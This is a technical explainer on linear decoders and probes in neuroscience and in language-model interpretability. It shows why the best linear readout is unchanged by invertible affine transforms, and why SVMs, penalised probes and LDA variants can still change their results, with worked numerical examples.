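# What linear readouts measure: linearly accessible information and invariance under invertible transforms

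## Representations, linear readouts and the information they report

A linear readout predicts a property of an input from a weighted sum of the numbers a system produces in response to that input. Neuroscientists call it a linear decoder and apply it to recordings of brain activity, for instance to test whether an area responds differently to cats and dogs. Machine-learning researchers call it a linear probe and apply it to the internal activity of artificial neural networks. In both fields, researchers treat a readout that predicts well as evidence that the system carries information about the property.

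The readout works on a representation, the vector of activities that a system produces for an input. The activities can be spike counts of neurons, signals of voxels (the small volumes into which a brain scanner divides tissue) or outputs of units in a network. A vector with d entries is a point in d-dimensional space, so a set of inputs produces a cloud of points.

For an example from neurons, take Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, who recorded from a region near the end of the monkey's visual pathway for recognising objects. Two macaques looked at 77 greyscale pictures from eight groups, among them human faces, vehicles and foods. At each recording site the researchers counted spikes in four consecutive windows of 50 milliseconds, starting 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. With 256 sites, one presentation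 of one picture gives 1,024 numbers. (They did not record all the sites at once. They joined sites from different sessions into one vector, on the assumption that the sites vary independently.)

A language model produces vectors of the same kind. It takes in text as a series of tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and each of its layers produces a vector at every token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of these vectors has 4,096 entries. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, gave this model true and false sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and kept the vector at the final full stop, where it can contain information from the whole sentence.

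From here, decoding and probing studies follow much the same procedure. Every vector gets a label, such as "vehicle" or "true". The researchers fit a readout to some of the labelled vectors, without changing the brain or network, and then test its predictions on the vectors they held out. The fraction it gets right is the held-out accuracy. Hung and colleagues' readout predicted the correct group on 94% of held-out presentations (guessing would give 12.5%) and the correct picture out of 77 on 72% (guessing would give 1.3%). Poulis and colleagues report a related score, the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher weighted sum than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On simple statements about cities, their probes scored close to 1 from the fourth layer on.

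### The readout and its boundary

Written out, the two-class readout is

y = sign(w·x + b),

where x is the representation, w is a vector with one weight per coordinate, w·x is the sum of each coordinate times its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose a readout of two neurons has weights 2 and −1 and constant −3, and that a positive result means "cat". Spike counts of 5 and 2 give 10 − 2 − 3 = 5, so the prediction is "cat". Counts of 2 and 4 give 4 − 4 − 3 = −3, so it is "dog".

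The prediction changes where w·x + b = 0. The points that satisfy this equation form a line when x has two coordinates, a plane when it has three, and a hyperplane when it has more. A hyperplane is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change any prediction, so accuracy depends only on the direction of w and the position of the boundary. Some methods of fitting w also depend on its length.

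For more than two classes, a common approach is to fit one readout per class to separate it from all the others, then pick the class whose readout gives the largest weighted sum. Hung and colleagues did this for their eight groups.

The formula does not specify how the weights are chosen. Meyer and Rust (2018), in *Single-exposure visual memory judgments are reflected in inferotemporal cortex*, compared four decoders of the form w·x + b on the same recordings from neurons that respond less to an image the monkey has seen before. One decoder gave every neuron the same weight, so it effectively counted total spikes. It predicted the monkeys' pattern of forgetting less well than a decoder that differed only in weighting each neuron by how much information it carried about novelty.

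### Three ways to choose the weights

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which goes back to work by Ronald Fisher in 1936, computes w from the mean vectors of the two classes, μ₁ and μ₂, and the within-class covariance, Σ. This matrix records how much each coordinate varies, and how each pair of coordinates varies together, among inputs of the same class. LDA sets w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) and, for equally common classes, puts the boundary through the midpoint between the means. Multiplying by the inverse gives noisy coordinates less weight and lets one coordinate cancel the noise in another. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe two voxels that share noise, only one of which responds to the stimulus. The other is useless alone but gets a sizeable negative weight, because subtracting it removes shared noise from the first. If both classes follow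 normal distributions with the same covariance, no rule, linear or not, makes fewer errors than LDA with the true means and covariance. The covariance is hard to estimate, however, because the number of pairs can far exceed the number of training examples. Meyer and Rust had 799 neurons, which form about 319,000 pairs, and only 107 images, each seen once as new and once as familiar. They set all the between-neuron terms to zero, which leaves a readout that weights each neuron by its own reliability and ignores shared noise.

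When one linear boundary separates the training classes without error, infinitely many others usually do too. The linear support vector machine (SVM) uses the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training point on either side, so only the nearest points determine its position. When the classes overlap, the usual version allows points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary but penalizes them, and the researcher sets the weight of that penalty relative to the width of the margin. Distance is measured in a straight line, in the units of the recordings.

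Logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability. It passes z = w·x + b through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which climbs from 0 to 1 as z increases, and fitting means finding the w and b that make the observed labels as probable as possible. Researchers commonly add a penalty, a term that makes large weights costly. A typical objective, from *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), is to minimise

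−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | sᵢ) + α‖w‖²

over N labelled sentences, where p(yᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of sentence i, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Some such term is close to unavoidable. If the training classes are separable and α is zero, the problem has no solution, since doubling w and b keeps the boundary in place while pushing every probability nearer to 0 or 1, and the fit improves forever. The penalty stops this, but it also influences which w comes out. Hung and colleagues noted that their coefficients differed from one form of penalty to another, although several types of classifier performed about equally well on their data.

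### Separability, held-out accuracy and mutual information

Two classes are linearly separable if some w and b make w·x + b positive for every member of one class and negative for every member of the other. The smallest interesting case where this fails has two units, each either on or off, with the classes defined by whether exactly one unit is on. The four possible vectors are the corners of a square, and each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners, so no line can separate them. Of the 16 ways to label the corners, only this one and the one with the classes swapped are not linearly separable. A linear readout can classify at most three of the four corners correctly, an accuracy of 75%, even though the values of the two units fully determine the class.

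Separating a training set proves little, because in d dimensions some hyperplane reproduces any two-way labelling of almost any set of up to d + 1 points, even if the labels are random. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) took a vector of 2,560 numbers from a small language model for each of 444 programming tasks, after the model had read the task but before it wrote any code. A linear readout of those raw vectors could match any pattern of passes and failures, so Di Cicco fitted the probe on 80% of the tasks, scored it on the other 20%, and repeated this over 50 random divisions. The probe predicted whether the model's code would pass its tests with an average AUROC of 0.881. Even a sound held-out score doesn't show what information the probe used, and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. After Di Cicco removed the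 linear effect of length from every coordinate, the probe still reached 0.842.

Which data the researchers hold out also matters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a readout that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog would succeed even on the retina if it were tested on new recordings of the same two photographs, because any two distinct images produce distinct responses there. To support a claim about cats and dogs in general, researchers have to test the readout on new cats and dogs. Hung and colleagues fitted their readout on 70% of the pictures and tested it on the rest, and accuracy fell only slightly. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on new sentences of the kind they were trained on, but scored close to 0 on negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which means that they ranked true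 and false almost exactly backwards.

Mutual information is the quantity that many readers take such scores to measure. It is the amount by which knowing the representation X reduces uncertainty about the property Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. Two equally likely classes carry one bit of uncertainty, so a representation that settles the matter has a mutual information of one bit. No decoder appears in the definition. Any reversible recoding of the representation, however contorted, leaves the value unchanged, a property that *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses as a check on its own formulas.

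Held-out accuracy gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. If a readout reliably beats chance on independent data, the mutual information must be above zero, but the bound can be far below the true value. In the example of the two on-off units, with all four corners equally common, 75% accuracy guarantees only about 0.19 bits, while the true value is one bit.

A linear probe's failure is even weaker evidence about what a network represents. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was white or black were 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%. Colour follows from ownership and whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't combine those two facts, for the same reason it can't separate classes on opposite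 diagonals of a square. Someone who had tried only the first labelling might have concluded that the network kept poor track of the board.

Accuracy and mutual information can even move in opposite directions. In a plain feed-forward image classifier, each layer computes its output from the layer before, so no layer can contain more information about the image's category than its predecessor. Yet Alain and Bengio, cited in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), found that the category becomes more linearly separable with depth. The later layers cannot add information, so they must be changing its form. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) describes the same trade-off between better separability and falling information.

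The same ambiguity affects comparisons between brains. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex following object training*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) decoded eight objects from equal numbers of recording sites in monkeys trained to tell the objects apart and in untrained monkeys. The discrimination score on held-out images was 3.31 for the trained group and 2.70 for the untrained group. Training could have raised this linear score by bringing more object information into the inferior temporal cortex or by rearranging the information already there into a form that a weighted sum can use.

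Some researchers argue that probes should be as expressive as possible because a weak probe underestimates the information in a representation. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) sets out the objection that a probe able to approximate any function may succeed because of its own computing power rather than because of the representation. Linear probes are popular partly because they are unlikely to solve the task by themselves.

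### Two claims about linear readouts

The first claim is that a linear readout detects only linearly accessible information, the part of the information about a property that some weighted sum can use. Stated this way, the claim is nearly a definition, but it raises the questions of how much information the readout misses and whether the information it detects deserves special status.

Multiplying every representation vector by the same invertible matrix, one whose effect can be undone by multiplying by another matrix, does not change how well the best linear readout performs. The multiplication can rotate the cloud of points, stretch it or mix all its coordinates, but the readout's weights can compensate for the change. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) states that two pretrained models whose representations differ only by such a matrix have exactly the same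 best linear-probing loss on any data.

This result applies to the best readout over all possible weights, which a training method working from a limited sample may not find. LDA with a full, invertible covariance matrix makes the same predictions before and after the transform. The SVM and penalised logistic regression generally do not, because stretching the space changes both the distances between points and the size of the weights that a given boundary needs. The version of LDA that Meyer and Rust used, which sets the covariance terms between neurons to zero, generally does not either.

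## Why an invertible linear transform cannot change the best linear readout

Suppose a laboratory fits a linear decoder to spike counts, and its software later starts counting every spike of one neuron twice. Halving that neuron's weight restores the original weighted sum, and so the original prediction, for every input, without refitting the decoder. An invertible matrix can do much more to a representation than double one coordinate, but adjusting the weights can always restore the original predictions.

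### A twin for every readout

Let x be the original representation and x' = Ax the transformed one, where the d-by-d matrix A has an inverse, A⁻¹. Take any readout w·x + b. In matrix notation w·x is wᵀx, where ᵀ stands for the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. Since x = A⁻¹x',

w·x = wᵀA⁻¹x' = w'·x', with w' = (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

The matrix (A⁻¹)ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. A readout with weights w' and the same constant b gives x' the same score that the old readout gave x. This holds for each input individually, so it doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs or on how w was chosen.

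Kamitani and Sawahata (2010) made this argument about brain scans in *Spatial smoothing hurts localization but not information*, a reply to a study that had drawn conclusions from the fact that smoothing the scans did not hurt decoding. Smoothing replaces each voxel's signal with a weighted average over its neighbourhood, which multiplies the whole pattern by a matrix K. If K is invertible, the weights wᵀK⁻¹ applied to the smoothed pattern classify every scan exactly as w classified the original. As a demonstration, they blurred a photograph of 120 by 109 pixels beyond recognition, then recovered it by multiplying the result by the inverse matrix.

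Conversely, any weights w' for the transformed representation x' give the same scores as the weights w = Aᵀw' for the original representation x. Every readout of x' therefore has the same accuracy as some readout of x, and vice versa, so the best accuracy is the same for both representations. The same holds for anything else that depends only on the scores and the labels, such as the AUROC or the whole curve that trades misses against false alarms as b varies. With more than two classes and one readout per class, matching each readout in this way preserves all the scores, and therefore which class has the largest score.

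A readout with a constant term can also compensate for a constant shift. If x' = Ax + t, then w'·x' equals w·x + w'·t, and changing the constant to b' = b − w'·t removes the extra term. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the rules for w' and b' and note that the second requires the readout to have a constant, so a readout that must pass through the origin can't compensate for a shift. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* appends a coordinate that always equals 1 to the representation. The constant b then becomes one more weight, and a single larger matrix performs both the multiplication and the shift.

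The matrix and the shift have to be the same for every input. Subtracting each neuron's average rate and dividing by its standard deviation, with both numbers fixed in advance, is an affine transform, so it does not change how well the best linear readout performs. Dividing each vector by its own length is not an affine transform, because the divisor differs from one input to the next. The proof does not cover the many network layers that normalise their vectors in this input-dependent way.

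### Maps that drop or add dimensions

Researchers often apply linear maps that have no inverse. For example, they keep 50 of 800 neurons, average neighbouring voxels into larger ones, or project the data onto a few principal components (the directions along which it varies most). Each map has the form x' = Mx, where M has fewer rows than columns.

Half of the earlier argument survives. For any weights v on the reduced representation,

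v·(Mx) = (Mᵀv)·x,

so the original representation has a readout with the same scores, and its best linear accuracy is at least as high. Discarding dimensions can never raise the best linear accuracy. It can lower it, because the reverse step may fail: a readout w of the original has a twin only if w = Mᵀv for some v, which means that w must be a weighted sum of the rows of M. If the map has thrown away a direction that w needs, no choice of v brings it back. Kamitani and Sawahata draw the line in the same place: smoothing is invertible, but downsampling to fewer voxels is not, and can destroy information.

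How much accuracy falls depends on which directions M keeps. If M has a single row, equal to the weights of the best readout for a property, it reduces 1,000 coordinates to one number without lowering accuracy for that property, though it may well make the representation useless for reading out every other property.

Decoders often improve after a researcher reduces the number of dimensions. This is consistent with the argument above, because the improvement comes from better fitting. With fewer weights to estimate from the same examples, the fitted readout can come closer to the best one, even if the best one has become slightly worse.

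A linear map into more dimensions leaves the best linear accuracy unchanged if it is one-to-one, meaning that it never sends two different vectors to the same point. The columns of M are then linearly independent, so for every w there is at least one v with Mᵀv = w, and usually infinitely many. Every readout of x is therefore also available from Mx. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂) preserves the readout x₁ + 4x₂, which can be computed with weights (1, 4, 0) or (0, 3, 1), among others. The map also adds no new readouts, because v·(Mx) = (Mᵀv)·x means that any linear readout of Mx is already a linear readout of x.

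Many network layers first expand a vector with a matrix and then apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate. If the matrix is one-to-one, any gain in linear separability must come from the nonlinear function. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, prove this for a measure related to accuracy. They consider only boundaries that keep every member of a target class on the correct side, and count the fewest members of other classes that fall on that side too.

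Wei and colleagues also checked the pairing in a vision transformer, an image classifier that cuts a picture into patches and computes a vector for each. They trained it on 100,000 images from 200 classes. In each of its 12 blocks, a matrix expands every patch's vector from 384 numbers to 1,536. They fitted a boundary for each class on one side of this expansion, calculated the matching boundary on the other side, and checked whether the two classified every image the same way. The results differed in 84 of 7.2 billion comparisons, which they attributed to rounding error.

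When they instead fitted boundaries separately on each side, the results often disagreed. In the untrained network, the search on the expanded side found a better boundary in all 12,000 comparisons, although the best possible boundaries on the two sides were equally good. Each of those better boundaries had an equivalent boundary on the other side, which the search there did not find.

### LDA and the Mahalanobis distance

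LDA does find the twin, because its formula for the weights obeys the same transformation rule. Write δ = μ₁ − μ₂ for the difference between the class means, so that w = Σ⁻¹δ. Multiplying every vector by A turns the means into Aμ₁ and Aμ₂, and their difference into Aδ. The covariance is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ within a class. Each factor picks up an A, one of them transposed, so Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. Fitting LDA to the transformed data therefore gives

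w' = (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ = (A⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹A⁻¹Aδ = (A⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹δ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw,

which is exactly the twin. The midpoint between the means moves with the data, so the boundary ends up in the matching place. A constant shift t drops out of both δ and Σ, and affects only b.

The same cancellation shows that the transform leaves alone the quantity that fixes LDA's accuracy. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the classes,

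D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The quantity δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance, measures how far apart the means are relative to the spread within the classes. It gives more weight to differences along directions where the spread is small. An invertible linear transform A changes δ to Aδ and Σ to AΣAᵀ, so the quantity becomes (Aδ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ). A and Aᵀ cancel with their inverses, leaving δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

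To get an error rate from D, suppose that the two classes are equally likely and normally distributed with the same covariance. With the LDA weights, the mean scores of the two classes differ by w·δ = D². Within each class, the score has variance wᵀΣw = D², so its standard deviation is D. The boundary lies halfway between the two mean scores, so it is D²/2, or D/2 standard deviations, from each. The error rate is therefore Φ(−D/2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

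Wu and Hao (2021), in *Quadratic Discriminant Analysis by Projection*, give the error for any other weights a as well, with the boundary again at the midpoint:

Φ(−|a·δ| / (2√(aᵀΣa))).

The readout's error is smallest when a points along Σ⁻¹δ. If the weights follow the transformation rule, both a·δ and aᵀΣa are unchanged, so even a bad readout has a counterpart with exactly the same error.

### A worked example

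In a two-neuron example, both neurons respond more strongly to cats than to dogs, with a mean difference of δ = (1, 1). Their noise is independent, with variance 1 for the first neuron and 0.25 for the second, so Σ = diag(1, 0.25), the matrix with these two numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. LDA divides each difference by the corresponding variance and gets w = (1, 4), which gives more weight to the less noisy neuron. This gives D² = δ·w = 1 + 4 = 5, so D is about 2.24 and the accuracy is Φ(1.118), or 86.8%. The first neuron alone would give D² = 1 and an accuracy of 69.1%, and the second alone would give D² = 4 and an accuracy of 84.1%.

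Now apply the matrix A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], written row by row. It replaces the first coordinate with the sum of the two and leaves the second as it was. The mean difference becomes (2, 1). The noise is no longer independent, because the second neuron's fluctuations now appear in both coordinates:

AΣAᵀ = [[1.25, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]], with inverse [[1, −1], [−1, 5]].

Multiplying this inverse by (2, 1) gives w' = (1, 3), and D² = 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, as before. D² is unchanged because the new weights give each transformed response the same score it had before the transform. For example, the response (2, 1) originally scored 2 + 4 × 1 = 6. The transform turns it into (3, 1), which scores 3 + 3 × 1 = 6.

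The second coordinate did not change, yet its weight fell from 4 to 3 because the first coordinate now carries part of the second neuron's signal. If A had added four times the second neuron to the first, the second weight would have been 0. A weight is therefore a questionable measure of a neuron's importance.

Whitening is an especially useful transform because it turns the covariance Σ into the identity matrix, which makes the Mahalanobis distance equal to the straight-line distance between the means. It is possible for any invertible covariance. In this example, doubling the second coordinate raises its noise variance from 0.25 to 1, so both coordinates have unit variance. The mean difference becomes (1, 2), whose length is √5, the same as D. *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks* (2018) relies on this invariance to bring Gaussian classes into a standard form before analysing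 them.

### Readouts fitted to a finite sample

So far we have used the true means and covariance Σ. In practice, researchers estimate them from training data, and the estimates can be poor. The invariance still holds. Transforming the data multiplies the sample means by A and changes the sample covariance from Σ̂ to AΣ̂Aᵀ. The true means and covariance change in the same way, so the same algebra applies to the estimates.

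As long as the sample covariance is invertible, LDA makes the same prediction for every test input before and after the transform. Wu and Hao state this for any invertible affine transform of both the training and the test data. *EPEM* (2020), a paper on fitting LDA to incomplete data, includes a corresponding theorem for any number of classes. Normal distributions are needed only for the error formula Φ(−D/2), not for the cancellation or the identical predictions.

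With two classes, the sample covariance can have full rank, and therefore an inverse, only if there are at least d + 2 training examples. Meyer and Rust had fewer examples than coordinates, as did Di Cicco, so the formula for full LDA could not have worked as written in either case. A common remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix that has an inverse.

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) notes that shrinkage can slightly break the invariance. The paper describes inputs by their similarity to chosen reference points, using the product (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ) for input x and reference point a. Without shrinkage, any invertible affine transform leaves this similarity unchanged, because the transform cancels as it does for D².

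Two other methods have the same property as LDA. The first is least squares, which chooses the weights and constant that minimise the average squared difference between the score and a numerical label. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) proves its invariance by considering the scores rather than the weights. The proof puts the training vectors, with their mean subtracted, into the rows of a matrix. For any weights, the list of scores is a weighted sum of the matrix's columns. An invertible transform replaces the columns with combinations of one another, which leaves the set of possible weighted sums unchanged. Least squares picks the weighted sum closest to the labels, so it picks the same one before and after the transform.

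This shows that the best readout's scores on the training data stay the same after the transform. For the scores on new inputs to stay the same as well, only one set of weights must produce those training scores. When there are more coordinates than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data equally well but can give different scores on new inputs. Software that selects the shortest of these weight vectors can therefore produce a different readout after a transform.

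In *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, Zhao, Sur and Candès (2020) observe that in logistic regression without a penalty, the probability of the observed labels depends on the inputs and the weights only through their products w·x. After an invertible transform of the inputs, every set of weights can be converted into one that gives the same products, so converting the best weights for the original data gives the best weights for the transformed data. Zhao and colleagues use this to transform correlated coordinates into independent ones, where the mathematics is easier, and then convert the answer back to the original coordinates.

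Separable training classes are an exception, because the unpenalised problem then has no solution. An invertible transform preserves separability, so it can't fix this. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, studied normally distributed inputs when the number of coordinates grows in proportion to the number of examples. Once the ratio of coordinates to examples passes a sharp threshold, which depends on the size of the true weights, the probability that an optimum exists tends to zero. Most probes of large networks probably have enough coordinates to be in this regime, and the penalty they then need generally breaks the invariance.

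### Noise and rounding after the transform

The proof recovers x from x' exactly, which is possible only if nothing disturbs x' after the transform. In the two-neuron example, shrinking the second coordinate tenfold reduces its mean difference from 1 to 0.1 and its variance from 0.25 to 0.0025. It still contributes 0.01/0.0025 = 4 to D², so accuracy remains at 86.8%. But if we then add independent noise of variance 1 to the shrunken coordinate, its contribution drops to 0.01/1.0025, or about 0.01. This lowers D² to 1.01 and the best readout's accuracy to 69.2%, hardly better than without the second neuron.

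The same noise does much less harm if the coordinate is larger when the noise arrives:

| Treatment of the second coordinate | D² | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, or any rescaling without noise | 5 | 86.8% |
| Stretch tenfold, then add noise | 4.85 | 86.4% |
| Add noise without rescaling | 1.8 | 74.9% |
| Shrink tenfold, then add noise | 1.01 | 69.2% |

If noise n is added after the transform, the representation is Ax + n. Applying A⁻¹ gives x + A⁻¹n and, by the invariance, does not change the best linear readout's performance. Noise n added after the transform is therefore equivalent to noise A⁻¹n added to the original representation. A⁻¹ amplifies the noise in directions that A shrinks, and in the example it multiplies the noise by ten and its variance by 100.

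This matters in practice for the brain, because every stage of processing adds its own noise. In *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits*, Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues (2017) modelled how information about a stimulus passes from one layer of neurons, such as the retina, to the next. They measured this information by how precisely the best local linear estimator recovers the stimulus, which is the counterpart of D² for a continuous stimulus.

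Zylberberg and colleagues built two model populations of 100 neurons with the same average responses, nearly the same variability and exactly the same amount of linearly accessible information. The populations differed only in how their noise was correlated. When the researchers added equal, independent noise to every neuron, one population lost far more information than the other.

The fragile population's noise forms a long, thin cloud, tilted slightly away from the direction in which the mean response moves as the stimulus changes. A readout can exploit the cloud's thinness, but a little extra noise widens the cloud. In the robust population, the noise lies mostly along the signal direction, so a little more noise makes less difference. A researcher who decoded the first layer would get the same score for both populations and could not tell from it which one serves the next layer better.

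Recording equipment also adds noise after the transform. If two brain areas represent the same objects in forms that differ only by an invertible matrix, the best linear readouts of their actual activity are equally good. The best readouts of the recordings may not be, because the electrode or scanner adds noise that does not scale with the activity.

Rounding has a similar effect. Take a matrix that turns (x₁, x₂) into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 1.000000001x₂. In exact arithmetic it is invertible, and subtracting one new coordinate from the other and rescaling recovers x₂. But many networks compute in 32-bit numbers, which hold only about seven significant digits, so the computer will usually store the two coordinates as the same number, and x₂ can no longer be recovered. Kamitani and Sawahata similarly warn that the inverse of smoothing is not robust to noise that enters after the smoothing.

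## Why support vector machines and penalised probes can change their results

An invertible linear transform doesn't change which scores linear readouts can produce, because every readout of the old representation has a counterpart on the new one with the same scores. Training an unpenalised logistic regression depends only on the scores of the labelled examples, so it selects the counterpart of the original readout. Training a support vector machine (SVM) or a penalised probe also depends on the length of the weight vector w. This length usually differs between a readout and its counterpart, so training may select a readout with different scores after the transform.

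### The penalty after a transform

Multiplying w and b by a positive number doesn't move the boundary, so the SVM needs a convention to fix their size. The usual one gives the nearest training points on either side scores of exactly 1 and −1. Their distance from the boundary is then 1/‖w‖, so the widest margin belongs to the shortest w. For separable classes, training means minimising

‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

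where yᵢ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other.

On the transformed data Ax, the SVM minimises ‖v‖² subject to yᵢ(v·Axᵢ + b) ≥ 1. Let u = Aᵀv, which is the readout of the original representation that gives the same scores as v. The constraints become yᵢ(u·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1, exactly as before the transform. The quantity to minimise does not return to its old form. Since v = (A⁻¹)ᵀu,

‖v‖² = uᵀA⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀu = uᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹u.

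An SVM trained on Ax is therefore the same as an SVM trained on x with the penalty uᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹u in place of ‖u‖². This also holds for overlapping classes, because the loss for points inside the margin or on the wrong side depends only on the scores, which the substitution does not change.

In the simplest case, A only rescales the coordinates, multiplying coordinate j by sⱼ, and the penalty is the sum of uⱼ²/sⱼ². If a coordinate shrinks tenfold, a readout needs a weight ten times as large to get the same contribution from it, and the square of that weight is 100 times as large. Using a direction that the transform shrinks therefore adds more to the penalty than before, while using one that it stretches adds less.

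The same substitution works for any method that adds ‖w‖² to a loss that depends only on scores and labels, such as penalised logistic regression or ridge regression (least squares with this penalty).

### A prediction that flips

Suppose an SVM is trained on two examples, (1, 1) in the positive class and (−1, −1) in the negative class. The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the line between them, which gives w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0. A test point at (−0.5, 1) scores −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, so the SVM puts it in the positive class.

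Shrinking the second axis tenfold moves the training points to (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the test point to (−0.5, 0.1). The SVM's weights are now about (0.990, 0.099). The test point scores −0.495 + 0.010 = −0.485, so it is classified as negative.

The old boundary is still possible on the shrunken data, where the weights (0.5, 5) reproduce all the old scores, including 0.25 for the test point. But their squared length is 25.25, compared with 0.99 for the SVM's new weights. The old boundary now passes within 0.2 of the nearest training points, while the new one stays 1.0 away.

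A much smaller change would have been enough. If the second axis shrinks to a fraction s of its old size, the SVM's boundary in the original coordinates is x₁ + s²x₂ = 0, and the test point changes sides once s falls below about 0.71. Two training examples aren't enough to determine which boundary is better, so the SVM's result depends on how it measures distance, which changes with the units of each axis.

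In *Sphered Support Vector Machine*, Hochreiter, Mohr and Obermayer show the same effect on a small two-dimensional data set. They trained an SVM, rescaled the data in one direction, trained a second SVM and mapped its boundary back to the original coordinates. The two boundaries differed, and so did the number of training points that determined them.

If A is a rotation or reflection, AᵀA is the identity matrix, so the penalty stays at ‖u‖² and the SVM makes the same predictions. Uniform scaling, which multiplies every coordinate by the same number c, divides the penalty by c². If the classes are separable and the SVM allows no errors, its predictions still don't change, because the same u has the smallest norm. Otherwise, the researcher has to adjust the strength of the penalty to get the same readout. If the objective is a loss plus α‖w‖², this means replacing α with c²α. For any other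 A, the penalty is heavier on some directions than on others, and the SVM's boundary changes on some data sets.

Yao and colleagues therefore list a penalised probe as unchanged only by transforms that preserve distances, which is right if α stays fixed. Researchers often fix α, and then even scaling all the vectors equally can change the probe's results. Yao and colleagues also note that in language models the vectors passed from layer to layer tend to grow longer with depth. If they double in length, the penalty from a fixed α is only a quarter as strong. Differences in probe accuracy across layers can then partly reflect the weaker penalty, unless the researcher tunes α separately for each layer.

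### LDA variants and nearest-mean readouts

LDA with the full covariance picks the twin because the covariance changes along with the data. Researchers who modify the covariance usually lose this. A simple form of shrinkage adds a constant λ to every variance, which gives the weights (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix and δ is the difference between the class means. Fitting this version to Ax and translating the weights back to the original coordinates gives

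u = (Σ + λ(AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹δ.

The matrix (AᵀA)⁻¹ is the same one that appears in the SVM's penalty. Shrinkage has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance λ to every coordinate. If the transform shrinks a coordinate tenfold, this noise has a variance of 100λ in the original units, so the readout makes little use of that coordinate.

LDA with a diagonal covariance has the opposite weakness to the SVM. It divides each coordinate's mean difference by that coordinate's variance, so it adjusts correctly to any rescaling of single coordinates. But it ignores noise shared between coordinates, and a rotation can turn independent noise into shared noise.

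A still simpler readout assigns each input to the class whose mean is nearest in Euclidean distance. Its weights are δ, the difference between the two class means. After an invertible transform A, the new weights correspond to u = AᵀAδ in the original coordinates, so every direction that A stretches gains influence, whether or not it is reliable.

The two-neuron example from the invariance proof shows how much these differences can matter. Both neurons have a mean difference of 1, and their independent noise has variances of 1 and 0.25. The earlier shear adds the second neuron's activity to the first coordinate.

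| Readout | No transform | Shear | Rotation by 45° | Second coordinate shrunk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA, full covariance | 86.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| LDA, shrinkage with λ = 0.1 | 86.7% | 86.6% | 86.7% | 71.0% |
| LDA, diagonal covariance | 86.8% | 86.8% | 81.4% | 86.8% |
| Nearest mean | 81.4% | 84.1% | 81.4% | 69.3% |

These accuracies use the true means and covariance, so sampling error doesn't contribute to the differences. The shear cannot add information, but it raises the nearest-mean readout's accuracy from 81.4% to 84.1% because it shifts weight towards the second, less noisy neuron. The reverse shear, which adds the first neuron to the second coordinate, would lower the accuracy to 78.5%. A researcher who compared two brain areas with this readout could therefore report a difference of several percentage points even if the best linear readout performed equally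 well on both.

### Standardising, whitening and truncating

Routine preprocessing can have the same effect. Standardising each coordinate with a fixed mean and standard deviation leaves the best linear readout as good as before, but it changes which readout an SVM finds. It also cancels any earlier change of units. In the example with two training points, standardising would stretch the shrunken axis back to its original size and restore the original prediction.

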